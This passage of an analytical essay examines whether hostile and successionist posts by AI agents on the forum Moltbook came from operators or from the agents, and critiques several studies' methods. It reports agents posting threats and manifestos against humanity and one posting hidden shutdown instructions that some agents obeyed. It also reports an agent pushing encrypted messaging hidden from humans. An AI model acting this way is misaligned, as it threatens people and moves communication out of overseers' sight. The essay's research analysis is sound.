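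However, the site had reset every agent's key, so even an agent that ran entirely on its heartbeat would have stopped posting unless its operator reconnected it. Of 629 agents that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of his data.

Li also reports that human-run agents came back first, since 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. If operators had been behind the anti-human posts, those posts should have returned with them, but the posts became rarer. Operators may have lost interest in manifestos and moved on to advertising, which rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of posts after the restart. But the fall in anti-human posts is just as compatible with agents having written the manifestos unprompted.

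The 87.7% may be a side effect of the method. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record, whoever was running it. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.5, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If he left it in, the rule would class nearly every agent that returned promptly as human-influenced, along with any author of a famous January post who was still posting in February.

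Some details in the paper conflict. Li says that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but his start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart. The shorter figure fits only if the shutdown began on 1 February, a date he gives elsewhere. In another passage of the later version, he says that heartbeat agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts his main account.

Two findings that supported the timing measure in the first version were no longer significant in the larger dataset. The most irregular agents had been more likely than the most regular ones to belong to Twitter accounts with no followers (28.5% compared with 18.3%), and their posts had shown more signs of human prompting, such as advertising. Without these findings, the shutdown was Li's main check on his method. He acknowledges that he had no posts whose origin he knew for certain. Researchers could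 produce such posts by running their own agents and prompting only half of them by hand.

### Activity by day and night

Zhang and colleagues found that agent activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. Luo and colleagues, however, reported that the agents in their sample posted almost evenly around the clock, with an evenness score of 0.984, where 1 means the same number of posts in every hour.

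These findings conflict less than they seem to. If activity rose and fell smoothly over the day, the busiest hour could have more than twice as many posts as the quietest and the score would still be about 0.984. Neither pattern is good evidence of who chose the content. An agent will stop posting at night if its operator closes the laptop it runs on, and a post made in the middle of the night in New York may come from an operator in Berlin, where it is already morning.

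A very high number of posts is better evidence of automation, but a person can still be behind it. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. Nobody could keep that up by hand, but one person could write a script to do it. The researchers also say they did not check that every account was non-human.

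### Four accounts and one possible controller

The best evidence that a person was directing posts about freedom from humans comes from four accounts. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone together wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments in Li's first dataset. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. They posted 99.8% of their comments with a readable time on 5 February. Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts.

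Three of them, all but WinWard, also wrote the "awakening" and "autonomy" posts that ranked second, third and fourth by score in Zhang and colleagues' data. If Li is right, several agents' apparently independent demands for freedom were largely one person's campaign, which would also explain why the posts' titles and phrases were so similar.

Li's later version contains some evidence against a single controller. The comments from each account varied more than a typical agent's, which he says may mean that several people were involved, or that one person used varied prompts. Four people running the same script on the same feed could also have left comments within seconds of each other. But it would be a strange coincidence if all four had hardly commented before or after 5 February.

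Even if one person ran the four accounts, that wouldn't show what the person believed. They mostly commented on new posts with few upvotes, where their comments would be prominent, so the aim may have been just to get attention. WinWard and MilkMan also wrote of partnership between humans and AI, which is an odd message for a successionist to spread. Cybercassi, who wrote "NUCLEAR WAR", was not one of the four.

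Coordination was common elsewhere on the forum too. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total. The largest operation posted the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. The number of names a message appears under is therefore a poor estimate of how many people, or separate agents, were behind it.

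### How long a prompt's influence lasts

Li claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to each other. In his first version, he gives it a half-life of 0.65 replies, so it is mostly gone after two rounds. If this were right, an operator who started a thread about human obsolescence would have little effect on the rest of the discussion.

But Li based this figure on word counts. The average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 in replies to replies in threads started by human-influenced agents, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by autonomous agents. The fall was almost the same in both, so it can't measure human influence, which the autonomous threads were supposed to lack. It mainly reflects that replies are shorter than posts, and even a one-line reply such as "Agreed, humans are finished" would carry the operator's message.

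In the later version, Li gives separate half-lives of 0.58 for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones, and says the two kinds become alike after two rounds. His averages don't fit that claim well, because opening posts by human-influenced agents were nearly twice as long as those by autonomous agents, but two replies down, the comments in their threads were less than half as long. Only 267 threads went that deep. To measure influence, researchers would have to check whether the replies kept to the operator's subject and opinion.

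### Instructions from operators

Operators rarely publish the instructions they give their agents. Scott Alexander searched Twitter for people discussing their Moltbook prompts and found three examples, including "go viral" and "post something provocative". A fourth came from an agent that described its prompt instead of carrying it out. He wrote that most of the four amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral", but warned that the sample was very small and that people with more controlling prompts may be less likely to admit to them.

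If an operator asked an agent for something provocative and got a manifesto against humanity, the operator would not have chosen the subject. The post would echo the operator less than a dictated one would, and the operator might be as surprised as anyone by the result.

Some operators deny steering their agents. The person behind the agent that founded the forum's lobster religion said it happened "while I slept". Another operator's agent posted hidden instructions for other agents to switch themselves off, and he said it had gone rogue after he asked it to save the environment. Alexander doubts both stories. Operators have reason to make such claims, because an agent that acts on its own gets more attention than one that follows orders.

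It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is following orders or acting out of loyalty. An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, which alarmed some human readers because people would not be able to read the messages. The app it favored turned out to be one its own operator had built. Alexander suspected that the agent was too loyal to its operator, and that the operator was perhaps also controlling it directly to some degree. The agent may have been told to promote the app, or it may simply have helped build it and kept talking about it.

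*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that operators' files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, so harmful posts need not reflect the agent's own intentions. The paper is right about harmful posts, since an operator can write a persona that hates people. But its claim about what the files determine is too strong for many agents because, as the paper acknowledges, some operators give precise directions and others leave a great deal open. An instruction to "have opinions", for example, doesn't determine what those opinions are.

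### Prompting by the platform

Some of what looks like an operator's influence comes from Moltbook. Its SKILL.md file, which every agent receives, included a suggestion to "start a discussion about AI/agent life", so an agent could write about its relations with humans without its operator mentioning the subject. Li matched 1.37% of all posts to this suggestion. Posts that clearly followed any of the file's suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with about 8 for the rest.

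The phrase "my human" also came from SKILL.md. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes early examples, including "My human gives me AUTONOMY". The wording encourages an agent to write as a member of one group about a member of another, though it doesn't imply hostility. The manifestos also divide the world into agents and humans.

The share of posts using the phrase fell from 17.2% before the shutdown to 4.4% afterwards. Li attributes this fall to a disruption to the platform's suggestions, but he treats the fall in anti-human posts as evidence that operators had been behind them. Both declined over the same period, and he gives no test that would show why they need different explanations. A simpler possibility is that many early agents never came back and the new ones wrote about other things.

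### Habits that pass from operator to agent

Luo and colleagues looked for influence that operators had not necessarily intended. Moltbook links most of its active agents to their operators' Twitter accounts, so the researchers could compare the posts of 10,659 agents with up to ten recent tweets by each operator. They scored the posts and tweets on 43 features covering topics, values, emotion and style, and calculated a rank correlation between agents and operators for each feature. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents ranked in the same order as their operators, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

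| Feature | Correlation between operators and agents |
|---|---|
| Share of capital letters | 0.174 |
| Words about cryptocurrency | 0.166 |
| Negative wording | 0.153 |
| Words about AI | 0.101 |
| Words about philosophy | 0.101 |
| Political leaning, as rated by a language model | 0.061 |
| Words about care and harm | 0.038 |
| Words expressing joy | 0.001 |

Of the 43 correlations, 37 were statistically significant. They were also higher than when the researchers paired agents with operators at random, so the forum's general interest in AI and cryptocurrency can't explain them. But they were small. With the largest correlation, one ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other, and with the median, 0.067, it accounts for less than half a percent.

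Ten tweets are only a rough guide to a person, which probably makes the measured links weaker than the true ones. Luo and colleagues also say that a person's own style correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15 from one platform to another. But the paper they cite for this is about how speakers adapt to each other in dialogue, so that range may not be a good benchmark.

The averages could hide a stronger effect among people with strong opinions. In 29 pairs where both the operator and the agent took clear political positions, the correlation was 0.676, though the researchers warn against generalising from such a small and selected group. Operators and agents who write about the end of humanity are also few, so a weak link across all 10,659 pairs doesn't rule out a strong one among them.

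None of the 43 features measures views on succession. The closest is the list of philosophical words, which includes "humanity", "consciousness" and "purpose", but people who dread the end of humanity use these words as much as people who welcome it. So an operator who tweeted warnings about AI would count as a good match for an agent that posted threats against people.

### Whether the influence came through ordinary use

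Agents could resemble their operators because of deliberate instructions, so Luo and colleagues tried to rule these out. About half of the agents had no bio, the short public description on their profiles. Among these agents, 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, and the median correlation was slightly higher, at 0.074. They conclude that what operators put in the bio is unlikely to be the main cause.

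However, an agent with no bio may still have long, detailed instructions in its SOUL.md file, which the researchers could not see.

They also found that pairs who were alike in one respect, such as emotional tone, tended to be alike in others, such as style. They argue that this fits a general influence from everyday use better than separate instructions about each trait. But the same pattern would appear if operators gave a single instruction to "write like me", with some old tweets attached, or wrote the posts themselves. To address the last possibility, the researchers removed agents that people seemed to be controlling. Most of the correlations remained, but one of the two filters used Li's cut-off of 1 and so has some of the same weaknesses.

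Agents' disclosures about their operators are stronger evidence that private material reaches the forum. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for personal information that was not in an agent's bio, and found it in posts by 34.6% of the agents. Most of it was about work, but some concerned health or money. When people checked a sample of the posts that the model was confident about, 12% were false alarms. Some details may also be invented, since agents do make up experiences. Even so, it's hard to believe that thousands of operators told their agents to publish such things.

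This shows that facts about an operator can reach a post without the operator ordering it, but it doesn't show that the operator's outlook can. Of the posts that revealed such facts, 47.4% were negative or mocking in tone. Some of these may only describe an operator's misfortunes, but an agent that mocks its operator is probably not repeating the operator's own opinion. The mockery more likely comes from the agent's training text.

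### Whether the tweets came first

Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that operators' tweets "temporally strictly predate" the agents' arrival on Moltbook, and argue that the agents therefore can't have influenced the tweets. Their description of the data collection contradicts this. They gathered the agents' posts on 2 February and each operator's most recent tweets on 7 February, without excluding tweets written after the agent joined.

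For people who tweet often, all ten tweets could date from the week when Moltbook was famous. Some operators probably tweeted about their agents' posts or quoted them. The researchers removed the standard tweets people send to claim an agent, but a tweet such as "my agent has just declared war on humanity" would have stayed in. The correlations could therefore partly reflect agents influencing operators, or both reacting to the same news.

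Agents' influence on their operators is unlikely to explain all of the similarity between them. An operator's use of capital letters, for example, probably didn't change because of an agent. The problem is more serious for talk about AI and philosophy. The researchers could check by repeating the analysis with only the tweets that operators wrote before their agents joined, since the data goes back to 2007.

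### Looking for successionist operators

Neither these studies nor Alexander's account of the forum identifies an operator who holds successionist views. The press reports on the manifesto and on Cybercassi's posts don't name the people behind those agents. This is only weak evidence that successionist operators are rare, because hardly anyone has asked operators what they think. About 17,000 people were behind the registrations, many of them interested in AI, so some may well have held successionist views.

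People can have many other reasons for wanting an agent to announce the end of humanity. Alexander was sure that a person had organised the campaign for Shellraiser's cryptocurrency. Others may have wanted to gain followers, make a joke or test what their agent would do. A person who feared AI might even tell an agent to write a frightening post to alarm the public. Li says that his method cannot distinguish manipulation from testing or artistic performance.

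Even if successionists' agents are more likely than others to post about human obsolescence, most of the agents that do so could belong to other people. Suppose one operator in a hundred is a successionist, and successionists' agents are ten times as likely as other agents to post about the subject. Successionists would still own only about 9% of the agents that did so.

### Asking the operators

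The interview study *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. The researchers asked operators what they had first wanted their agents to do, how the latest posts had come about and whether they had changed the agents' instructions. They also had operators pass questions to their agents and return the answers unedited. One question was how the agent shaped its human's perspective and posts on X, if at all, so the researchers allowed for the possibility that agents might influence their operators.

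A study of succession would have to start from posts on the subject, because a general sample would contain too few. Luo and colleagues' sample of 44,588 posts would include only about 210 anti-human posts at the rate Zhang and colleagues found, and some of those would be jokes. Researchers could collect several hundred posts about human obsolescence by different agents and sort them by hand into forecasts, endorsements and threats. They could then compare these agents with others that ran on the same models and joined at about the same time but had never posted on the subject.

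They would then ask both groups of operators whether they thought AI would replace humanity and whether they would welcome it. They should ask this before mentioning the agent's post, so that operators don't adjust their answers to defend or disown it. They could check the answers against tweets the operators wrote before the agent existed, especially if the people rating the tweets didn't know what the agent had written. If successionists were no more common among the operators of agents with obsolescence posts than in the other group, there would be little reason to think the posts reflected the operators' beliefs.

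To find out whether an operator had ordered a post, the researchers would need the agent's SOUL.md, memory files and prompts from before the post appeared. Operators could refuse to share them, or remove embarrassing lines first. Asking the agent would be less reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its post without any record of what caused it.

Testing whether operators influence their agents through ordinary use would require an experiment. Researchers could recruit successionists and people who oppose succession, give each person an identical new agent, and have them use it for everyday work for a month without telling it what to post. The agents would then join a private copy of the forum, where they would all see the same feed. If the successionists' agents endorsed succession more often, the researchers could swap memory files between agents and see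 whether the endorsements moved with the files.

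## The view that agents add something new

A model can combine what it has learned in ways that nobody wrote down, and agents on a forum also read each other's posts. Agents might therefore have added something to the human case for AI successors that came from neither their training text nor their operators. A forecast of human obsolescence might also mean more coming from an AI than from a human.

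### What would count as new

An agent could contribute a premise that human writers had overlooked, such as a reason why machines would need people for longer than Moravec supposed. It could also contribute evidence, perhaps from its own logs, or combine familiar ideas in a new way. Or it could write from a standpoint that no human has, since no person has run as several copies at once or had a different model installed overnight.

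Wholly new ideas are rare among people too. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that ideologies mostly grow when people remix existing material. Effective accelerationists, for example, took their physics from Jeremy England and much of their view of capitalism from Nick Land. Demanding more of agents would be unfair, so a new combination of old ideas should count as a contribution if it gives readers a reason to change their minds about succession.

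It is easier to show that an idea is old than that it is new, because one earlier text is enough to show it is old and no search of human writing can be complete. People can also reach the same idea independently, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone, but nobody can be confident that a model trained on much of the public internet has done so.

### Lost memory and replaced models

Many agents write about losing their memory. Dube and colleagues quote one whose memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". The complaint is accurate, but they trace the theme to OpenClaw's SOUL.md file, where the agent reads, "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory."

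Human writers had also explored this situation. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that a person's identity extends as far back as their memory. The film *Memento* (2000) follows a man who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos, which other people exploit, much as an agent's operator can edit its files.

In the ten posts that Dube and colleagues reproduce, no agent uses its own memory loss to question succession. One could have pointed out that, although the manifesto by "evil" promises victory to a "we", an agent that keeps nothing between sessions would not remember the promise or enjoy the victory.

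In "The Same River Twice", posted on 29 January, an agent wrote that an hour earlier it had been Claude Opus 4.5 and now it was Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company. It compared the change to waking up in a different body and concluded that it was "the *pattern* that reconstitutes itself when the right conditions arise". The title comes from Heraclitus, and the post also attributes a line to Seneca that is probably invented. Moravec had argued in *Mind Children* that a person is a pattern and not the material that carries it, so he thought a patient could survive having a robot surgeon transfer their mind to a computer.

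The event was new, because no person has ever had their brain replaced and kept their diary. But the agent's account of what the change felt like is weak evidence. Kimi could read the files the agent had built up under Claude, but it had no access to what had happened inside Claude, so it could not compare the two models' internal workings. A researcher could learn more by replacing the models of many agents and checking which habits survived.

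After an hour of reading about theories of consciousness, another agent asked whether it was really fascinated or only producing what fascination looks like, and wrote, "I genuinely can't tell." The value of AI successors may depend on whether they have experiences, so an agent with reliable knowledge of its own experiences could contribute something that no human writer can. This agent couldn't provide that knowledge, even though it was considering its own case.

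### Dependence on "my human"

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that the phrase "my human" appeared about 94 times per thousand messages in Moltbook's first three and a half days. He writes that the phrase has no parallel in human social media and seems to have become a norm among the agents. But Moltbook's own instructions contained it, and people who run accounts in the voice of a cat or dog had used it for years.

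The agents' dependence on their operators could still matter to the argument about succession. Scott Alexander found an agent that expressed worry about joining a "computeless class" of "agents and humans who missed the window". Many people in the technology industry already feared that AI would leave them in a permanent underclass, and the agent extended that fear to some AIs.

This is one of the better candidates for a new combination of ideas. Most obsolescence posts treat AIs as one group that will benefit together, but an old agent whose operator stops paying for it has more in common with a redundant worker than with the newest model. If AIs compete with each other, the end of human dominance may not necessarily be good for most of them. But Ted Chiang had already come close to this idea in his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about digital creatures who depend on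 a few owners to keep them running after their software platform becomes obsolete.

### Agents that mock the manifestos

On 6 February an agent made fun of the forum's manifestos in a post titled "You're not building the future—you're debugging your loneliness". It told other agents that they wrote about freedom at 3 a.m. and at weekends, when their humans had closed their laptops. It called them "useful tools having an identity crisis during downtime".

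The joke has a precedent in Marvin, the depressed robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who complains that people give him menial tasks despite his enormous brain. But the agent also made a factual claim about when manifestos appear, which could have been new evidence. It offered no data and had no obvious way to know where other agents' operators lived or when they slept. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues found that agents were busiest at night, though neither study timed the manifestos separately.

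A post called "Moltbook is Broken" gave a more general explanation, that votes reward drama and certainty, so agents will learn to be loud instead of useful. People have made the same complaint about human social media for years. It may be less true of Moltbook, because researchers tested whether agents there adjust their posts to the votes they receive and found no sign that they do.

Among the posts that Dube and colleagues reproduce, the best example of an agent adding something new concerns software security, not succession. An agent reported that another, Rufio, had scanned 286 add-on programs for agents and found one that posed as a weather service while stealing passwords and keys. The first agent proposed that every add-on should carry a list of who wrote, checked and vouched for it. It compared this list to the chains of transmission that Muslim scholars use to judge sayings attributed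 to the Prophet Muhammad. Dube and colleagues could not trace the comparison to any of the agents' identity files.

If the scan took place, the post contained new evidence and a practical proposal, although programmers had long used digital signatures for a similar purpose. An operator may have suggested the scan, but readers could check the add-on themselves, which they cannot do with an announcement that humanity is finished.

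### What discussion adds

An argument can improve when someone objects and its author answers. Holtz found that this rarely happened in the early days. Of 115,031 comments, 93.5% received no reply. Posts usually got their first comment within half a minute, but when one agent responded to another, the second responded to the first at some point in only about one in five cases.

Holtz's data stopped on 31 January, when many conversations were only hours old, but later data show a similar pattern. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads over 40 days. Their classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and conflict in only 0.01%. It may have missed disagreement that agents expressed as mockery, such as the remark about "edgy teenage energy". Still, even a good objection won't improve an author's argument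 if the author doesn't come back to the thread.

Much of the text was also copied. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of messages. The most common template, which began "we are drowning in text", had 2,623 copies. Among the messages that were not duplicates, pairs shared very few words, and Holtz concludes that agents copied templates whole instead of adapting them. This matters because remixing means changing what one copies. But a count of shared words would not detect an agent restating another's argument in its own words.

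Dube and colleagues suggest why discussion adds so little. They inspected one agent's set-up and found that its context window held about 25,300 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions, tool descriptions and other fixed material before it read any posts. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. The agent kept nothing it read unless it saved it to its memory files.

The small share matters less than it sounds, because a short question can determine an entire long answer. The lack of memory is a better explanation, because an agent that reads a strong objection and then forgets it may post the same bad argument again. Dube and colleagues propose testing this by giving agents a lasting memory of the feed and seeing whether they begin to learn from each other.

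### Whether agents change one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such learning directly. They scored how similar posts were in meaning, much as Feng and colleagues did, and compared 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards:

change = average similarity to the other post afterwards − average similarity beforehand

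The change centred on zero and looked much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day. If agents took up ideas from the posts they commented on, it should usually be positive.

They also tested whether votes changed what agents wrote. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, say, ten and identified the top- and bottom-scoring 30% of each group. If an agent learned from votes, its next group would be more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. The researchers found no more of this shift with the real scores than with randomly shuffled ones. In a third test, agents with at least ten posts were as likely to move away from the forum's average content as towards it. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

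These tests are better at detecting a change of subject than the adoption of an argument. Suppose an agent reads "NUCLEAR WAR" and uses Cybercassi's reasoning in one of its next 20 posts. If that post's similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.025. Such cases could be important for the history of an idea, but the tests could still miss them among thousands of comments that had no effect.

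Alexander describes a likely case of one agent influencing another. An agent called AI-Noon, which reminded its operator of Islamic prayer times, had taken on the character of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging, apparently learned from AI-Noon the distinction between *ikhlas* (sincere devotion) and *riya* (devotion for show). Eudaemon_0 used the distinction to criticise insincere agents and went on mentioning it constantly. Alexander suspects that a messaging app kept AI-Noon's words in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, one agent's influence on another can last when software preserves what the second agent learned. The distinction is centuries old, so only its application to agents was new.

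Later data suggest that a forum can also develop its own ideas by attracting and keeping agents that already fit it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 42 submolts using an archive covering January to May. The average difference between the submolts' vocabularies rose by about a third. Newcomers already resembled the submolt they joined, and agents that fitted in remained active for longer, but agents that stayed for a long time did not come to write more like their neighbours. Posts close to a submolt's usual content also tended to score higher.

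Some of this may reflect subject matter, since an agent that joins a cryptocurrency submolt will probably begin by writing about cryptocurrency. The dates are also inconsistent, because the trend covers 18 weeks but the archive's 100 days span only 15 calendar weeks. If the main finding holds, a submolt about AI successors could become more uniformly successionist without any agent persuading another, because its members would have brought their views from their training or their operators.

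### Original work outside the forum

Thin posts don't show that language models are incapable of original argument. Models now produce original results in mathematics, but a Moltbook agent writes each post in a single call to the model, perhaps because its operator asked for something provocative, and has no reason to test the argument first. The same model might do much better if someone asked it for the strongest new objection to Shiller and gave it time to find and criticise several. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success at this task, because a computer can check a proof, while philosophers still disagree about whether AI successors would be better than people.

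### An agent's forecast as evidence

An argument is equally good whether an AI or a person wrote it. If Cybercassi is right that machines need people to run the power grid, the point would be just as good in an essay by Moravec. Who wrote a post matters more when the writer gives no argument and asks readers to trust the claim.

An agent's bare forecast is evidence only if agents are more likely to post it when it is true than when it is false. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which divides the first probability by the second. The rule for updating a belief is

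new odds = old odds × P(post if the forecast is true) / P(post if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI will replace humanity by 2100. If agents would post this forecast equally often whether it was true or false, seeing it leaves the reader's estimate at 10%. If they would post it 1.2 times as often when it was true, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the estimate rises to about 11.8%.

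The ratio could be slightly above 1. If succession is likely, human experts may have noticed signs of it and written about them, and models may have learned to repeat their forecasts. But a reader who has already considered those experts' work should not count it again because an agent repeats it. Models also learn from novelists who wrote about robot rebellions because they made good stories, which pushes the ratio back towards 1.

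Readers should count many copies of a post as one piece of evidence. Ten independent forecasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a 10% belief to about 41%, but ten posts from the same template should raise it only to about 11.8%. Posts by agents that share a model and read the same feed fall somewhere in between, probably closer to the copies.

A forecast from an AI system with a scored record would deserve more weight. Suppose a system had answered a thousand questions about future events before anyone knew the outcomes. It had correctly predicted 80% of the events that later happened and wrongly predicted 20% of those that didn't. If it then predicted a similar event, that forecast would have a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise someone's confidence in the event from 10% to about 31%.

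A record like that would be weaker evidence of how well agents can predict the end of human dominance, because that question is very different from those that forecasters can score within a few months. It would still be better than no record, and agents could start building one. Alexander mentions an agent called bicep that tried to predict what Moltbook would be like in six months. Those six months ended in the summer, so anyone could now compare the forecast with what happened. Most obsolescence posts give no probability, and many give no date, so nobody can score them.

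### Why a threat is different

The manifesto by "evil" is a threat, and a threat is about what the speaker will do. It should therefore change a reader's view of that agent, its operator and the safety training of its model more than their view of humanity's prospects.

The likelihood ratio for a threat compares how often dangerous agents would post it with how often harmless ones would. A harmless agent might threaten humanity because its operator gave it a villain's personality. An agent with a workable plan would have good reason not to reveal it on a forum that people read. So a public threat may be weak evidence of a plot, and in principle it could count slightly against one.

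An operator whose agent posts a threat should still investigate, because even an agent that is only role-playing can do damage if it has the tools. Checking its files, recent commands and permissions takes little time. A vague forecast about 2100 doesn't call for the same response, since there may be nothing on the operator's computer to fix.

Unlike most forecasts, a threat can also lead other agents to act, because they may read it as an instruction. At least some agents did comply with attack posts. That is a reason to remove a threat even if its author never meant it. A threat that a model wrote with little prompting would also interest the company that trained the model, because it would reveal a training failure before an agent acted on the threat.

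### AIs as carriers of successionist ideas

Agents might strengthen successionism without inventing anything, by passing human ideas back to people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit predicts that AIs will spread successionist ideas in softer forms, such as talk of partnership or claims that AIs deserve moral consideration. He also expects human ideologies to spread more easily if they match what AIs already tell people, especially about AI consciousness and rights. An essay that few people read could influence many more if chatbots learned its argument and repeated it in conversation.

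Kulveit writes that the overall effect is unclear, and he offers examples instead of measurements. He notes that some ChatGPT 4o personas have persuaded people to campaign for AI rights. He thinks typical assistants, such as Claude Opus 4, are more cautious, accepting that succession is possible in theory but emphasising protecting humans.

According to Alexander, chatbots that talk at length with vulnerable people sometimes develop a kind of religion in which the AI is awakening and its human partner has to help. Agents on Moltbook produced similar faiths without a human partner, and one posted hundreds of invitations to join a faith called Emergence. When someone asked xAI's Grok for a message to the forum, it wrote that agents and humans should "treat suffering-like signals as suffering" and stop thinking in terms of "us vs them". Alexander believed the message was real and quoted it at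 length on his blog, so an AI-written appeal for moral consideration reached a large human audience.

These cases fit Kulveit's prediction about the softer forms, but they are only weak evidence that AIs spread successionism. Someone who becomes convinced that an AI can suffer may want to protect it and still want humans to stay in charge. People who already believed in AI rights may have steered their chatbots to agree. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to talk with an ordinary assistant about either humanity's future or an unrelated subject, then asking both groups about succession some weeks later.

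The hostile posts may have had the opposite effect. Most people who heard about them did so through news stories and screenshots about machines that wanted to wipe out humanity. Someone who first encounters the idea of AI successors in "Total Purge" seems more likely to fear it than welcome it.
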